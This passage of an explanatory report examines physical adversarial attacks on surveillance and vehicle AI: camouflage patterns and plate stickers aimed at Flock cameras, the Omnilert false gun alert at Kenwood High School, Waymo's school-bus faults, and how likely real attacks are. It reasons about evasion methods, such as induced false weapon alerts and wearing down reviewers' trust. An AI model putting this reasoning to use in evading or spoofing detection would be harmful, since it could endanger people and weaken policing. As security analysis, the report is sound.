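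Swearingen keeps his strongest patterns offline so that camera makers cannot train their software on them. This is a sensible way to keep the patterns working, but it also prevents other researchers from checking them. He also has a financial interest in the results. His crowdfunding campaign for the clothing had raised more than $130,000 by the end of August, against a goal of $5,000, according to Shared Security Podcast's *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?*.

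### The Yaris and the Flock camera

On 7 August 2026, at the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas, Swearingen and the car channel Donut Media drove a 2009 Toyota Yaris wrapped in one of his patterns past a Flock camera. "We proved it was effective," Swearingen told TechCrunch, though he said the wheels had been a challenge. Carscoops reported that the camera could see the car but did not classify it as a car, and cautioned that this was a single test. According to Cluley, the detection software logged nothing.

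Donut Media's video followed a few weeks later. Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* describes a less impressive result than the first reports had suggested. The camera classified the unwrapped Yaris as a vehicle with more than 90% confidence. Swearingen said the camera saves a photograph only at 75% or above, so the wrap had to lower the score below that. With the bodywork covered, the camera still detected the car, and at times the pattern appeared to have no effect. The camera stopped triggering only after the team covered the windows too.

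So the video is evidence that a Flock camera failed to trigger on a car whose windows were covered. Carscoops doesn't say how many passes the car made or mention a comparison with a plain wrap. Plain vinyl over the windows might also have lowered the score, because windows are one of the things that make a car look like a car.

The 75% threshold comes from Swearingen, not Flock. If it is correct, a car that does not trigger the camera is not just left out of an index, but also leaves no saved photograph for an officer to look at later. That is hard to reconcile with the August reports that the camera recorded the car, unless they meant a live video feed.

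It is also unclear whether the camera read the plate, which the wrap left uncovered because obscuring a plate is illegal. If Flock's software looks for a plate only after it has detected a vehicle, missing the car would also mean missing the plate. If it looks for plates separately, it could still have logged the number, and the driver would have gained little. Cluley's statement that the software logged nothing suggests the first possibility, but Carscoops' account of the video does not show which is correct. That account includes no comment from Flock, and nobody independent of the project appears to have repeated the test.

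### Patterns on and around the plate

Other designers target the plate reader directly. Max Harari has designed a greyscale pattern for a frame around the plate. According to The Blaze, it is meant to stop the software from detecting the plate while leaving it readable to people. The journalist Benn Jordan has shown a clear sticker that interferes with the software's detection and reading of the characters, though people can still read them. Carscoops wrote that even police directly behind the car would probably not notice the sticker.

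If plate-reading software fails to find a plate, it has no number to log, but if it misreads the characters, it may log a number that belongs to someone else. A sticker that causes such a misreading could add false entries to another driver's record or lead police to stop the wrong car.

Kate Rose's clothing line, Adversarial Fashion, is designed to feed false data to license plate readers and, according to Digital Trends, waste their time and computing power. This is an appearing attack, and it does not hide the wearer or any car. DeFlock The USA, which campaigns against Flock's cameras, warns that shirts printed with license plates are not a proven countermeasure and could give people a false sense of security. Many systems also check an object's shape, speed and position on the road, which a pedestrian in a printed shirt cannot imitate.

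### Protection from tracking, or help for offenders?

Swearingen says he wants people to be able to "opt out of being tracked", and that the cameras made him uneasy about attending a protest. Flock operates more than 120,000 plate readers across the US, according to the ACLU's *Despite 'New' Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat*. In Michigan Public's *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (2026), Clare Garvie of New York University's Policing Project argues that police can now look up where anyone was at any given time, including when they visited a doctor. Washington Examiner's *Flock safety called its critics 'terrorists.'* (2026) notes that civil liberties groups object that the government can track drivers this way without a warrant.

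Critics also object to the cameras' errors. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* reports that Flock's cameras in Roseville, California, read plates correctly only 29% of the time. It also cites a Los Angeles Police Department audit in which 32% of the cars that Flock's cameras flagged as stolen were false positives. That figure is a share of alerts, not of all plates read. If cameras read 100,000 plates, correctly flag 17 stolen cars, and misread 8 other plates as matching stolen cars, then 32% of the alerts are wrong even if every other plate was read correctly. Even so, police have stopped innocent drivers at gunpoint after incorrect matches.

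Police leaders say the cameras help them find stolen vehicles and missing people, and a preliminary study suggests that they may deter car theft. Flock, which sells the cameras, says its technology supported more than a million investigations and incidents in 2025, assisted in about 20% of solved cases where police use it, and helped locate more than 10,000 missing people (FOX 5 Atlanta, *Flock fear*). "Assisted" does not mean that the police would have failed without the cameras. But if even a modest share of the benefit is real, a method that reliably hid cars could make it harder for police to solve some crimes and find some missing people. Flock's chief executive has said that critics of the company want to "normalize lawlessness", according to the ACLU (2026), but the remark was not about patterns.

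How much privacy a pattern provides depends on what its user wants to keep secret. Suppose a pattern hides a car from 90% of the cameras it passes, which is far better than anyone has demonstrated on the road, and the car passes 20 cameras a week. The cameras would then record the car twice a week on average instead of 20 times, which makes the driver's routine much harder to reconstruct. But if each camera's chance of recording the car is independent, the car would go completely unrecorded in only 12% of weeks, and a single record can place someone at a protest or a clinic.

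A conspicuous pattern also creates new ways to find its user. Carscoops joked that the Yaris would be easy to pick out of a line-up of a million cars. A witness could describe it, and any camera that detected it would record a distinctive feature. In preliminary work on aerial images, IQT found that patches may fool a detector but are themselves easy to find. If a system keeps its video, a newer detector might also find someone the old one missed.

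A full wrap is also impractical for offenders because it is slow and expensive to apply, covered windows make driving dangerous, and a stolen plate would be simpler. A discreet plate sticker is a more serious concern for police, because it would be as useful to a car thief as to a protester. It could also harm an honest owner, whose car would be harder to trace if stolen.

Changes to the camera network can protect far more people than a pattern meant to fool cameras, because they also cover drivers who do nothing to hide. In August 2026, Flock made misuse detection mandatory for all customers and cut its default storage period from 30 days to a week in some places, according to Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026). The ACLU argues that many of Flock's changes do not go far enough, because the threat to privacy comes from collecting and sharing location data on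 a large scale.

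## Can a surveillance system be made to see a weapon that is not there?

Gun-detection software already reports guns that are not there, even when no one is trying to fool it. Someone who wanted to cause a false alert would probably need only a realistic toy gun. Getting police to respond is harder, because people review the alerts first. But armed police still came to a Maryland high school in 2025 after reviewers had cancelled a false alert.

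### Kenwood High School, 20 October 2025

Taki Allen, who was 16, had finished football practice at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County and was eating a bag of Doritos while he and his friends waited for a lift home. The district's gun-detection software, made by the company Omnilert, flagged what Allen was holding. Baltimore County Public Schools published this timeline:

| Time | What happened |
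|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert issued an alert for review |
| 7:05 to 7:06 pm | Two of the district's safety managers and a police department representative reviewed the alert and cancelled it |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours |
| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

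Allen said police pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him (Griffin, 2025). They found only the Doritos bag.

Allen and three friends sued in November 2026, and Simpson (2026) summarises their complaint about the stop in *School’s AI Surveillance System Flagged Student’s Bag of Doritos as a Gun*. The students allege that eight officers ran towards them, several with guns drawn, then ordered all four to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. According to the complaint, one officer said, "It's the Omnilert", and another thanked the boys for not running away. The students also allege that the software had put the probability of a gun at 90%, though the district's timeline gives no score.

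### What the inspector general found

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education, a state watchdog, investigated after complaints that the system was ineffective and singled out students of colour. According to The Baltimore Banner, the office reported in November 2025 that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, with something sticking out slightly beyond his fingers, and not to the bag alone. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, adds that the object's reflective surface contributed. Omnilert's spokesperson gave Griffin a similar explanation, blaming the lighting, the bag's colouring and the way Allen held it. If that is right, almost any small object could set off the software if held the wrong way.

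People who saw the image disagree about how much it looked like a gun. Omnilert's monitoring staff checked it and forwarded it to the district because, the spokesperson said, it closely resembled a gun in someone's hand. He added that most people would still think so. The district's reviewers, who also received a short video, decided within two minutes that there was no gun. Police showed the image to Allen, who told Griffin that "it looked like a bag of chips". Omnilert did not release the picture, citing its privacy policy.

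The inspector general found no evidence of racial bias because the software analyzes objects and does not use race or gender. Allen is Black, and his grandfather still believes that bias played a part. The reported reasoning is incomplete, because such software can still make more mistakes about some groups than others. For example, an object may be harder to identify against dark skin in poor light. Ruling that out would require comparing the rates of false alerts between groups of students. The grandfather also asked whether the principal would have contacted police about white students, which no test of the software can answer.

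The principal had opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the picture. The investigators found that zooming in on a phone could cause someone to miss the cancellation notice. The principal told them that the notice went unseen until after the police had cleared the school grounds, despite an earlier attempt to reach the safety staff.

Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The district said it had trained administrators in person before switching the system on, but it had no attendance records, so the investigators could not confirm this. According to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, they also found that the district loses control over an alert once police are involved.

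Accounts of what the principal should have done also differ. According to Griffin's article, the call to the school's police officer followed protocol. But under the rules the district published six days later, that decision belonged to its safety department. Either the rule was unclear or staff did not know it well.

The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and train senior staff and police twice a year. The district accepted the recommendations and said it had retrained all administrators in November. Hoodline's *False Alarm at Parkville High School Questions AI Security in Baltimore County* (2025), an AI-assisted article, reports that police searched the school on 7 November after another Omnilert alert and found no weapon.

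### Did the system work as intended?

Omnilert called the Kenwood alert a "false positive" but said the system had responded as designed, according to Government Technology's *AI Monitoring Mistake at Baltimore Schools Sparks Controversy*. The district's superintendent said the program "did what it was supposed to do". This defence has some merit because the software over-reports on purpose, people are supposed to correct it, and the district's reviewers did so quickly.

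But Omnilert (2023) had promoted its product as covering everything from detection and human verification to notifying people in danger. By that description, the messages staff receive are part of the product, so a cancellation that a principal can easily miss is a flaw in it. The district was responsible for the rules and the training. Julian Jones, a county councilman and former fire chief, told The Baltimore Banner that "when something really, really bad happens, you have multiple failure points".

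The four students are suing Omnilert, the county, its school board, and individual school and police officials. They allege that police stopped and searched them unlawfully, that school officials lacked adequate procedures, and that Omnilert was negligent, according to *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents them. They want damages and a court order barring the county from using such software until it has proper procedures for checking alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. The group's press release, *Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026), also says school officials knew the system regularly produced false alerts. The students have not yet proved these claims in court.

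### Why nearly every alert is false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alerts if it watches thousands of harmless scenes for every gun. The share of alerts that are real is

$$\text{share real} = \frac{sG}{sG + F}$$

- $G$ is the number of times a year that a gun is visible to a camera.
- $s$ is the share of those guns that the software detects.
- $F$ is the number of false alerts a year.

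At the rate assumed earlier, one false alert per camera per year, the district's 7,000 cameras would produce about 19 false alerts a day. If a gun is visible five times a year and the software detects it four times, 4 of the year's 7,004 alerts are real, or about one in 1,750. If engineers eliminated nine tenths of the false alerts, the share would still be only one in 176. For half of all alerts to be real, each camera could produce a false alert only once in 1,750 years.

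The Baltimore Banner reports that district staff received "thousands" of alerts between 2023 and the inspector general's report, and that fewer than 1% required them to notify police. If "thousands" means 2,000 to 10,000 over two years, staff received roughly 3 to 14 alerts a day.

The inspector general found that Omnilert's monitoring service filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged, according to Matthews, whose article Newsweek produced with an AI assistant. If the other 4% became the district's alerts, the software flagged about 70 to 340 objects a day, 25 times the number of alerts the district received. That is roughly 4 to 18 per camera per year, so the assumed rate of one was too low for the software and too high for the district's alerts. These are rough estimates, partly because the inspector general counted 9,500 cameras and the district counts 7,000. The district pays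 $560,000 a year for the monitoring, or about $5 per student.

The students' complaint says the inspector general's report showed that more than 99% of alerts were false positives. As Matthews points out, the report did not go that far. Some of the alerts that did not require police involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, and a school may well want to know about a realistic toy gun. But an alert that does require a call to police may not involve a real gun either, so the share of alerts caused by real guns could be far below 1%.

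By the same arithmetic, a score of 90% can mislead. Suppose a detector's 90% scores are correct nine times in ten on a test collection in which half the pictures show guns. The odds of a gun are even before scoring and nine to one afterwards, so the score multiplies them by nine. In a school where only one gun-like object in 1,000 is a gun, the odds start at 1 to 999. Multiplying by nine gives 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9%. Omnilert's score may work differently, but no score can be read as the chance of a real gun unless it accounts for how rare guns are.

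### A detector without a camera

Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania had a similar problem with a very different sensor. The school helped test Wi-AI, made by CurvePoint, a company that grew out of Carnegie Mellon University. Small sensors near the entrances measure how people and what they carry change the path of Wi-Fi signals, and software looks for patterns that it associates with a concealed weapon.

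TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reports that the school's detector, Wi-AI, had trouble telling weapons from binders, metal water bottles and battery packs. The school had hoped for 95% accuracy, which could have made Wi-AI its main security system. "It's not near 95%, I could tell you that much," the superintendent said. The school switched it off and will get its money back. The chief executive of CurvePoint, which makes Wi-AI, blamed "environmental challenges" and said the school had been a test site, not a full deployment. Switching the system off was a reasonable outcome, since the trial was meant to find out whether it worked.

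Even the 95% target would have been too low for routine use. If the system wrongly flagged 5% of harmless people, a school with 1,500 students would get 75 false alerts every morning. Those alerts would also be harder to check than Omnilert's, because Wi-AI works without cameras and provides no picture in which a reviewer could recognise a water bottle. Staff would have to look at footage from a separate camera or search the student.

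### Have such systems found real guns?

AI detection systems have found some real guns, but public evidence is limited. A system in one school district identified six real firearms, according to Carder (2026), in *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?*. To judge that result, a buyer would also need to know how many false alerts the system raised and whether staff would have found the guns without it.

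When a Baltimore County school board member asked in 2024 what the cameras had found, the superintendent said that the system served mainly as a deterrent and offered a report on false alarms, such as those set off by water guns. She doubted that anyone could count how many people had behaved differently because of the cameras (WYPR, 2024). The cameras may deter people, and the number of guns found would not show this, but researchers could look for the effect by comparing gun incidents in similar schools with and without the software. After Kenwood, Jones said that the schools and the police had shown him cases in which Omnilert helped prevent "bad outcomes", but their joint statement describes none of them.

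Details may stay hard to get. Maryland is running a two-year study of weapon detection in schools, but the Maryland Center for School Safety's *MCSS Interim Report 2025* (2025) says the published reports will leave out information about individual schools and districts, which state law protects. There is a security reason for this, since a list of what each school's detectors miss would help someone planning an attack, but it also prevents parents from comparing how well the systems work.

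Omnilert's software also allegedly missed a gun in January 2025, when a 17-year-old shot and killed a 16-year-old student at Antioch High School in Nashville. A student injured in the shooting sued in May 2026, alleging that the system was running but did not identify the handgun before the first shot. The student also alleges that Omnilert failed to warn schools about known limits such as camera placement and lighting, a claim that SecurityInfoWatch's *Legal Brief* considers potentially more important.

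### What could someone do on purpose?

An attacker might use a false weapon alert to make armed police confront a particular person, much as "swatting" does with a hoax emergency call. An alert from a school's own security system may seem more credible than an anonymous caller, and it comes with a picture. But a false alert is harder to arrange than a hoax call, because the attacker has to get a suspicious object in front of a camera, preferably in the victim's hands, and may be recorded doing it. Two sets of reviewers then look at the picture, whereas a hoax caller only has to convince a dispatcher.

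The software is the easiest part of a surveillance system to fool. In the experiment described earlier, a printed pattern made a classifier label a toy turtle a rifle. But a human reviewer would see a turtle and cancel the alert. Human review therefore makes a sophisticated pattern less useful to an attacker than a crude replica, which can fool people as well as software. Cars have no reviewer, so the pattern is more useful against them than the replica.

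A second aim could be to make reviewers stop paying attention. Overwhelming them with the number of alerts looks difficult in Baltimore County. By the district's timeline, the Kenwood review took at most two minutes. At that rate, one team could check 30 alerts an hour, and it normally receives 3 to 14 a day. Omnilert's staff would also filter out many of the induced flags before they reached the team.

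An attacker would need fewer alerts to wear down the reviewers' trust. A reviewer who cancelled every alert without looking would already be right more than 99% of the time, and repeated false alerts triggered by toys would give staff another reason to ignore a camera or raise its threshold. The attacker could then carry a real gun past that camera. A single well-timed false alert could also draw staff and police to the wrong end of a campus.

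All this is reasoning about what could happen. Nothing in the reporting on Kenwood, Parkville or Hempfield suggests that anyone tried to cause a false alert. This is weak evidence that nobody has, because a prank that a reviewer cancels looks like any other false alert, and schools rarely publish their records. The camera experiments described so far don't show how easy it would be, because none involved a gun detector in use at a school. The tests on surveillance systems were meant to make software miss people or cars, and the turtle test used a general-purpose classifier.

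### Which people could stop it?

If Omnilert's staff forward 4% of flags and the district notifies police about fewer than 1% of those, fewer than one flag in 2,500 reaches police by the intended route. A deliberate false alert would be more likely than that to reach them if the attacker used something that looks like a gun. At Kenwood, an alert reached police by another route.

| Who or what handles the alert | At Kenwood | Effect on a deliberate false alert |
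|---|---|---|
| Omnilert's monitoring staff | Took the object for a gun and forwarded the image | Should stop a pattern that fools only software, but perhaps not a replica |
| District safety staff and police representative | Cancelled the alert within two minutes | Can use video to catch some of the replicas that look real in a still image |
| Cancellation message | The principal overlooked it | Prevents harm only if everyone who has the alert sees it |
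| Principal and school police officer | Reported a cancelled alert as a possible threat | Could revive a false alert that reviewers had caught |
| Police precinct | Sent officers, although a police representative had helped cancel the alert | Could check the alert's status first |
| Officers at the school | Detained students and found no gun | Could look for evidence of their own before drawing weapons |

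The district's review worked at Kenwood, but it could not protect the students because the principal's report bypassed it. One remedy is to send alerts to fewer people. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the district cancels 1,000 alerts a year and that each recipient has a 1 in 10,000 chance of mistakenly acting on any given cancelled alert. Sending every alert to 15 people would lead to an average of 1.5 mistaken reports a year, while sending it to three would lead to 0.3.

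Charles County, also in Maryland, sends Omnilert alerts only to its security team. "Principals are not security experts," its head of school safety, Jason Stoddard, told Griffin. His team reviews each alert before involving police, and can send the principal a picture to identify a student. Stoddard said the district had seen no false positives, but he also described calling parents about toy weapons, so he presumably meant that no false alert had led to a police response. The district is also smaller, so a rare mistake has fewer chances to occur there.

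The Lawyers' Committee recommends that cancellations go into the police dispatch system automatically, and that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending officers and tell them when a call began with an AI alert. At Kenwood, a status check would have shown that the alert had been canceled 11 minutes earlier. The check would also stop someone from reusing an old screenshot to get a police response, but it would not help if a replica had fooled both sets of reviewers, because the alert would still be active. The officers would then have to judge for themselves, and the committee argues that an AI alert alone should not justify a stop or search.

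The committee also wants the designated reviewers to agree before anyone overrides a cancellation. That would probably have prevented the armed response at Kenwood. But reviewers can wrongly cancel an alert about a real gun, and a principal who can see the gun should not have to reach them before calling the police. A rule could avoid this by treating what a person sees directly as a new report and requiring the reviewers' agreement only when the evidence is the cancelled alert.

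## Has anyone exploited this outside a test, and how likely is it?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a malicious attack that used a physical adversarial example against a vehicle or surveillance camera. People have interfered with robotaxis and security robots many times, but they used traffic cones, rocks and a tarpaulin. Driverless cars have also broken traffic laws repeatedly without anyone trying to fool them.

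### Looking for a real case

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, reviewed a public list of supposedly real-world attacks on machine learning, along with some well-known studies. They counted an attack as real only if it happened outside academic research and the perpetrator meant harm. They dropped cases that lacked a detailed account or relied on human effort alone, which left eight, none involving a vehicle. Several of the eight still did not meet their definition, because researchers had carried out the attack themselves or had reported a weakness that nobody was known to have abused.

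One was a real crime against face recognition. According to the 2023 preprint of the same study, fraudsters in China stole photographs of other people and used deepfakes to make the faces respond as a live person would. They got past a government tax office's identity check and obtained $77 million. Under a broad definition these deepfakes were adversarial examples, since they were meant to make a model give a wrong answer. But they imitated the face the system was checking for, which might have fooled a person too, and the account mentions no printed pattern or altered object.

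Attackers in other fields also seem to prefer simple methods. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) concluded that people who subvert machine-learning systems in practice use simple tactics. According to *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), the same group found no concrete evidence that any real attacker had used gradients to evade software that detects network intrusions. Criminals attack networks every day, so if gradient methods were worth the effort, they would probably have appeared there before they appeared on road signs.

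In 2019, Steve Povolny, who led McAfee's threat research team, saw no evidence that anyone had used these attacks against cars in the real world. In Information Age's *How to hack a self driving car*, he estimated that they were "a good decade out", or around 2029. The record so far is consistent with his estimate.

Real-world use against surveillance cameras is harder to judge, because people who fool a camera have no reason to tell anyone. The Def Con drive past a Flock camera was a demonstration by the pattern's designer, but people have bought patterned clothing and may already be wearing it past police cameras.

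### Waymo and the school buses

To be recognized, a deliberate attack on a driverless car would also have to stand out from ordinary faults, which are common. In the best-documented recent example of such a fault, Waymo's driverless taxis passed stopped school buses. American drivers must generally stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing.

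The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the US, opened an investigation on 17 October 2025 after a Waymo in Georgia failed to stop properly for a school bus, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the fault to a software release in wide use since mid-September. A car would stop or slow down for the bus, then drive on to clear the road because the software wrongly calculated that the car was blocking the bus. Waymo had already programmed its cars not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles, and this had caused no such trouble before. The new release introduced the error by changing how the cars predicted what other road users would do.

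So the car could label the bus correctly and still do the wrong thing. As in the Tempe crash, the software failed to predict what would happen next.

Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall in December. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions. It refused a request from authorities in Texas to suspend service in school districts, and the violations continued. Education Week (2026) reported in January that the Austin school district had documented 23 violations and Atlanta's schools nine. Another incident in Austin on 25 March became part of an NTSB investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

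On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to check whether the recall had fixed the problem. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one of the Austin incidents, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. The article's totals, 19 for Austin and six for Atlanta, are lower than the districts' own figures from January, so they may come from an older count.

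Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre (2026) in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that period, and a citation requires someone to record the violation.

A human contributed to at least one of the later incidents. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo with nobody inside correctly stopped for a bus in Austin. It then prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five cars with human drivers passed the same bus, according to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

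Waymo has also recalled its software for other faults that needed no attacker. In May 2025 it recalled 1,212 vehicles because they might hit roadway barriers (NHTSA, *Software May Cause Vehicle to Hit Roadway Barrier*, 2025). In June 2026 it recalled 3,871 because they might drive into motorway construction zones (NHTSA, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones*, 2026).

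### Would anyone recognise an attack?

Waymo's first known school-bus violation of this type happened on 22 September 2025. Its engineers had data from their own cars and a fault that kept recurring across the fleet, but they identified the cause only in October, when they looked into a rise in such events. A single attack would not cause a noticeable rise, and if the attacker had taken the pattern down, an engineer might find nothing at the site to explain the car's behaviour.

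Outsiders know about the school-bus violations mainly because they were recorded and reported. Austin's evidence came from cameras mounted on its buses, and NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the form that opened the federal investigation, lists "Media Reports" as the prompt. A private driver whose car brakes for a poster has no bus camera or reporter to document it, and will probably blame the car.

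Incident databases share this limit. The AI Incident Database, a large public collection of harms involving AI, held 1,366 incidents in March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Its entries come mainly from news and trade media, as *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) explains. An attack that nobody recognises as one would be missing or recorded as a malfunction.

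What we can infer from the lack of reports therefore depends on how often people would recognise an attack. If they recognised and publicised one in 20, a figure invented for illustration, 14 attacks would have about an even chance of producing no report, while 90 would have only a 1% chance. On that assumption, the lack of reports makes hundreds of attacks very unlikely but is only weak evidence against a dozen.

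Deadly attacks are more likely to be noticed, because investigators obtain the car's logs after a fatal crash. If they recognised 80% of such attacks, the chance of missing both of two attacks would be only 4%. The lack of reported cases is therefore fairly good evidence that nobody has used patterns to kill people on the road. It is weak evidence about pranks and almost no evidence about people who quietly hide from cameras.

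### Cones, barbecue sauce and missing signs

In July 2023, activists from the San Francisco group Safe Street Rebel began placing traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless taxis run by Waymo and Cruise. The cars stopped and did not move until someone removed the cone. The group opposed an expansion of robotaxi services that state regulators were about to vote on, and posted videos so that others could copy the method.

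There was an object on the bonnet, so the cars had misidentified nothing important, and stopping was reasonable. But as a way to disable a robotaxi, the cone was better than any printed pattern researchers have tested. It cost almost nothing, required no knowledge of the software, and worked on two companies' cars. The weakness is general. *Beyond Crash* (2026) cites research in which seemingly harmless physical conditions made cautious planning software stop a vehicle persistently.

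Other people have tried to stop machines from driving or watching by even cruder methods, none of which required computing an adversarial pattern. In Chandler, Arizona, people attacked Waymo's test cars at least two dozen times in the two years after testing began in 2017, throwing rocks and trying to force them off the road. In San Francisco in December 2017, people reportedly threw a tarpaulin over a security robot, knocked it down and smeared barbecue sauce on its sensors. Michigan Public reported in 2026 that opponents of Flock's plate readers had vandalised the cameras.

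Missing road signs kill people even when no AI is involved. Three teenagers died in Florida in 1996 at a junction where a stop sign was down. A jury found three young people who had been stealing road signs guilty of manslaughter, but an appeal court later overturned the convictions.

### Why an attacker might not bother

Sceptics have made two arguments since the first experiments on signs, one of them technical. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017), Lu and colleagues argued that the patterns of the time worked from too few distances and angles to fool a moving car. Later patterns have weakened that argument.

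The other argument, which has held up better, is about motive. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, pointed out that someone who wants cars to run a stop sign can cover it or knock it down, which works on human drivers as well as on software. A safe driverless car has to cope with missing signs anyway, since storms blow them over.

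*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) supports this. Drawing on experience of evaluating deployed systems, it found unsophisticated attacks more probable than adversarial examples and just as hard to defend against. Raff and colleagues extend the argument to attackers who know a model's inner workings. Anyone with that much access, they argue, probably has an easier way to do harm. For example, someone who can secretly alter a hospital's scans to change a diagnosis could more easily alter the written record.

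The skill required is another deterrent. In *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks*, Hamon and Junklewitz (2023), of the European Commission's research centre, tried to repeat a published attack on traffic signs. They had the attack's code and full knowledge of the target classifier. After fixing problems in the code and writing their own version, they got a success rate of 75% over simulated views, close to the published 78%. The rate fell to 55% with a different set of views, and to between 7% and 18% in a further simulation that combined several disturbances, such as a tilted patch, changed brightness and an altered viewing angle.

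The researchers then printed patches and put them on a real stop sign in a laboratory. The attack worked fairly well under different lighting, but adjusting the camera slightly could make it fail. In the limited time they had, they did not find a reliable way to make working patches. They concluded that an attack under real road conditions would take significant resources and knowledge, and that random changes to a sign might have a similar effect.

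This was one attack, and AI tools can now do much of the programming that took the two researchers so much time, though someone still has to print the pattern and put it in the right place. In a study published two years later, Ma and colleagues' false signs worked on production cars in 97% of runs.

### When a pattern might be worth the trouble

A designed pattern does have some advantages over a crowbar. How much each is worth depends partly on transfer.

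Putting up a strange poster is easier to deny as an attack than removing a stop sign, because the person responsible can call it art. The car also appears to be at fault, so its maker may get the blame. Denial is most plausible if the attack succeeds quickly, because cameras on passing cars may record every failed attempt. Hiding a real sign from a car with unknown software is therefore risky, given the 6.67% success rate on production cars. False signs need far fewer attempts.

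A missing stop sign endangers everyone, and a driver will probably report it. A pattern that people ignore could stay up for weeks and affect only cars that read signs by camera. That would suit someone who wants to embarrass a particular company and has nothing against other drivers. The transfer results show that a pattern can fool some systems and not others, but an attacker can't choose which car it fools without testing it on that car. Anyone can rent a popular car model for this, but robotaxis can't be rented for private tests, although an attacker could watch how passing ones react.

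**One pattern could fool a whole fleet.** Cars in ordinary traffic run software from many makers, but a robotaxi company may run the same release on thousands of vehicles. Waymo's school-bus fault, for example, affected 3,067 cars on a single line of releases. A pattern that fools one car in such a fleet should fool the others under similar conditions. The attacker still has to find that pattern, and none of the production-car sign tests described so far used a robotaxi, so nobody has shown publicly how hard this would be.

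A poster also affects only the cars that pass it. Hamon and Junklewitz say the risk would change substantially if someone attacked a whole fleet, but their scenario involves remote access to the cars or to the servers that supply their software, and an attacker with that access wouldn't need a poster. Uniform software also helps the defender. Waymo replaced the faulty release on every affected car in 12 days, and an update might stop a pattern from working even if the company issuing it had never heard of the pattern.

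**A driverless car has no driver to catch the error.** When the taped speed limit sign made a Tesla accelerate, the driver braked. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) says that without a driver, an attacker doesn't need to disguise the pattern from people, though it assumes white-box access to the car's image model. Passengers and passers-by could still notice an obvious pattern and report it.

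Removing the driver matters most when an error is slow enough for a person to correct. Drivers help less with sudden errors. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* cites a study in which patterns on the road surface pulled a car with automated lane centring out of its lane before a driver could react. Human backup can also fail when there is time, as it did in Tempe and with the remote worker in Austin. Removing the driver makes a successful attack more harmful, but it doesn't make the pattern more likely to transfer.

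Raff and colleagues cite an evaluation in which attackers who knew some details of a model succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for those who knew everything about it. This favours attackers who can obtain a car's software, which takes money and expertise.

These advantages make a false sign aimed at one company's cars more plausible than a hidden stop sign meant to cause a crash. The first confirmed case on the road will probably be a prank or a protest, perhaps by someone copying a published method. Hamon and Junklewitz call the likelihood "hard to estimate", and there are no data to calculate a yearly rate.

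Raff and colleagues expect that if companies improve only their ordinary security, the adversarial attack "will eventually become the lowest-effort attack vector". For now, they consider governments a special case because governments' opponents include other states with the resources to try many methods at once. A state could buy a car, extract its software and design a pattern with full knowledge of the target, but hacking the car would probably be more useful to it.

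### Who might try it?

| Attacker | Motive | Skill and access needed for a pattern | Easier alternatives | Plausible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prankster | Amusement or online attention | Little to copy a published pattern, much more to design one | A traffic cone, a copy of a real sign, standing in front of the car | Blocked traffic and sudden braking, occasionally a crash |
| Protester | To disrupt robotaxis or avoid tracking | Little to buy patterned clothing; a pattern for a particular fleet needs expertise and repeated trials | Cones and blockades; breaking or covering cameras | Delays, including for emergency vehicles; gaps in camera records |
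| Criminal | To avoid identification, stop a vehicle for robbery, or stage a crash for insurance money | Moderate for a plate sticker, if one works on the local cameras; high for a moving car | A stolen plate, a mask, blocking the road | Crimes that are harder to solve; injuries in a forced stop |
| State | Sabotage, or hiding people and vehicles from surveillance | High, but it can buy the target system and pay specialists to extract the software | Hacking cars or update servers, jamming signals, physical sabotage | Coordinated crashes or gridlock at worst; more probably, a few people or vehicles that cameras miss |

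## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

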